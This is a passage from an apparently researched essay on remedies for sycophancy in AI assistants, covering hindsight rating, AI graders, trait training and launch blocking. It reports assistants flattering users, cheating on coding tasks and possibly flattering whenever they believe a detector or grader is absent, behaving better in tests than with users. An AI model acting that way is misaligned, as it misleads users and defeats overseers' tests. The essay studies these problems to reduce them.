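| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. This result is the most direct evidence that changing the reward can help users without making the assistant less pleasant to use.

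Shopping is an unusually easy case, however, because the requirement is clear and the buyer immediately learns whether the product meets it. If a user asks whether to cut off contact with her sister, the consequences may take years to appear, and a simulator built from a flattering language model might predict that everyone will admire her honesty. Rating in hindsight also doesn't help if the user never discovers the mistake. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect a good purchase the assistant had talked them out of.

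The effect on sycophancy itself was small. On the TrustLLM benchmark, where a lower sycophancy score is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight model 0.667. Hindsight training on shopping alone did improve the score on a test for made-up facts, from 0.41 to 0.52. It may therefore work better against misleading information than against flattery.

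### Replacing the rater

Developers can also take the judgement away from ordinary raters. They might write principles, such as "correct a false premise even if the user seems attached to it", and have people or AI models apply them. In constitutional AI, as Liang and colleagues describe it, a language model gives the feedback that trains the reward model. For some tasks, a program can check the answer.

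| Source of the reward | Errors it can remove | Errors it can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Raters' private taste for kind or agreeable answers | Gaps in the principles, and literal or inconsistent readings of them |
| An AI grader | Fatigue, haste and some gaps in knowledge | The grader's own sycophancy and taste in style, repeated in every judgement |
| A program that checks answers | Any preference for agreement over a correct result | Loopholes in the check, and no guidance on questions it can't cover |

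Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as supporting the use of feedback from rules or AI models, because they trace sycophancy to people's preferences. That would follow if AI graders didn't share those preferences, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Papadatos and Freedman found that using Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI preferences, to select comments on poems made the comments less sycophantic, even without their penalty. They suggest that the model lacked direct human bias, or that it was too small to learn to favour sycophancy. But OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after training on preferences entirely from AI models.

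AI graders can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. If 62 out of 100 raters choose the answer that accepts the myth about brains, the fitted reward gap is about 0.5. An AI grader with an equally slight preference may choose that answer every time, and the fitted gap then keeps growing until training stops. Several different graders would help only if they made different mistakes.

Training on tasks with checkable answers avoids this problem on those tasks, but it doesn't teach a model how to treat a user who is upset or mistaken about something else. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during training on checkable answers. Most flattery is also about things like poems, plans and quarrels, which no program can grade.

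### Rewarding good traits

A more ambitious approach is to train the traits people would want in an adviser and hope they carry over to new situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for judging each answer.

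In one example, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. The criteria reward the assistant for clearly retracting the claim, explaining what the evidence does support, and not inventing another source.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained for just as long on ordinary data alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Jagadeesh and colleagues list sycophancy among the improvements, measured with the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. On a test of how models handle unhealthy emotional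 reliance, the score rose from 0.825 to 1.

They then tested how far the traits would spread. A model trained on beneficial behaviour only in health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, improved on health tests. These results are hard to explain as the models copying answers from their training.

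The trait-trained model was also harder to corrupt. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to play a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally well to instructions to be a careful adviser. The trait-trained model also degraded less after training on bad medical advice, but the model it was compared with in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the traits may not be the cause.

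Openness to correction could work against the other traits. An assistant with this trait should accept that it was wrong when a user has a good point, but it might also give up a right answer when the user merely objects. The opinion questions don't test this, so developers would need to measure both how often the model accepts right objections and how often it gives in to wrong ones.

This is the most promising result so far for changing an assistant's behaviour broadly, and it needed little extra data. But it comes from a single company and doesn't show whether people enjoy using the assistant. In one example, a user who was stopping a benzodiazepine, a sedative, said they didn't need a doctor and asked only for calming films. The comparison model suggested some. The trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urged the user to get medical advice, then suggested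 films. The warning is clearly better for the user, even though they had more or less asked not to get it.

### Blocking a launch

After withdrawing its April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. This rule might well have stopped the update. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and might let volunteers try some models early. But the promise didn't include a threshold for sycophancy, and OpenAI applies the rule to itself.

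A release test can also miss flattery that affects few users. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs on 30% of 500 test prompts, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the next version agrees every time with 2% of users and treats everyone else as before, the average rises by only 1.4 points, which the test can't reliably detect. Developers would have to run separate tests for vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated therapy patients suggest.

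Companies report progress on their own tests. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, except for "wet blanket" responses, which in ordinary English suggests dampening someone's enthusiasm. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that average scores for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, though openness to correction remained a relative weakness. Those scores cover truthfulness but don't measure sycophancy separately. ChatGPT-5.5 still affirmed most people's plans in Maier and colleagues' experiment, so better scores on company tests don't mean that assistants have become critical advisers.

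### Contradicting people too much

An assistant can lower its sycophancy score by disagreeing with everyone, which would make it less useful. Suppose users are right about 80 claims in 100. An assistant that agrees with 95% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones judges 90 correctly. After a crude penalty on agreement, it might agree with 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Its sycophancy would fall by two-thirds, but it would judge only 82 claims correctly.

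Tests should include users who are right and work that deserves praise. Coldness is hard to measure because people disagree about how much warmth they want. A correction can be kind, so a reward that scores accuracy and tone separately can encourage both. Penalising warmth as a stand-in for sycophancy would probably make the assistant less pleasant without making it more honest.

### If users prefer agreement

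The commercial objection is that a company that makes its assistant more critical will lose users to one that doesn't. People rate flattering answers highly, so a company could reasonably worry about this even if a more critical assistant would be better for its users.

But the loss of approval may be small. In the first penalty example, cutting agreement from 54% to 30% lowers the average approval score by 0.12. In the Bradley-Terry model, if two answers' scores differ by that much, raters would prefer the higher-scoring one 53% of the time. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers gave the honest assistant almost the same immediate rating as the misleading one, and a much better rating once they knew the outcome. A shop would also have reason to prefer the honest assistant, since customers would return fewer televisions.

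The objection is stronger for companionship and personal advice, where users may never learn that the assistant was wrong and may have come for reassurance. In those cases, a company that judges its assistant by how often people return has little reason to change it, and better training methods won't help if the company doesn't want to use them.

### Whether each remedy depends on the right explanation

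Most of these remedies assume a particular reason why assistants please users. Some would still work if that assumption were wrong, though not always as well.

| Remedy | Explanation it fits best | If the assistant seeks its grader's approval | If the assistant has habits or a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on agreement | The reward favours agreement | Works where the assistant expects the detector to catch it | Stops training from adding to the tendency, but leaves what was there before |
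| Hindsight | Raters can't foresee consequences | Works while the assistant expects someone to judge the outcome | May make it more honest in general |
| Different graders | Raters favour agreement | The assistant tries to please the new grader | Changes what the new grader tests, and perhaps more |
| Beneficial traits | Training shapes a character | Works while the assistant expects graders to reward those traits | Should spread to new subjects if it's a character, less if it's separate habits |
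| Blocking a launch | None in particular | The assistant may behave better in tests than with users | Works if the tests cover the behaviour |

Of the possible changes to the reward, the agreement penalty depends most on why the assistant is sycophantic. An assistant that simply drifts towards high scores would find gaps in the detector by trial and error. One that reasons about its grader could look for those gaps, and might flatter users whenever it thought the detector wasn't running. An assistant whose sycophancy came from pretraining would need more than the smallest penalty, or different training beforehand.

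Replacing the raters could work surprisingly well on an assistant that seeks approval. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, usually kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Such an assistant might stop flattering people once it learned that its grader disliked flattery, but start again if it came to believe that the grader had changed or was gone.

In the results on beneficial traits, training on health conversations changed how the model wrote code. This is hard to explain if training leaves only separate habits, but it fits the idea that training selects a character. However, a model that seeks approval could also have learned from the health conversations that its graders value honesty, and applied this to code. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to the trait-trained model could help decide between these explanations. If the model went back to flattering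 people only when it believed graders rewarded agreement, the training had mostly taught it what graders like.
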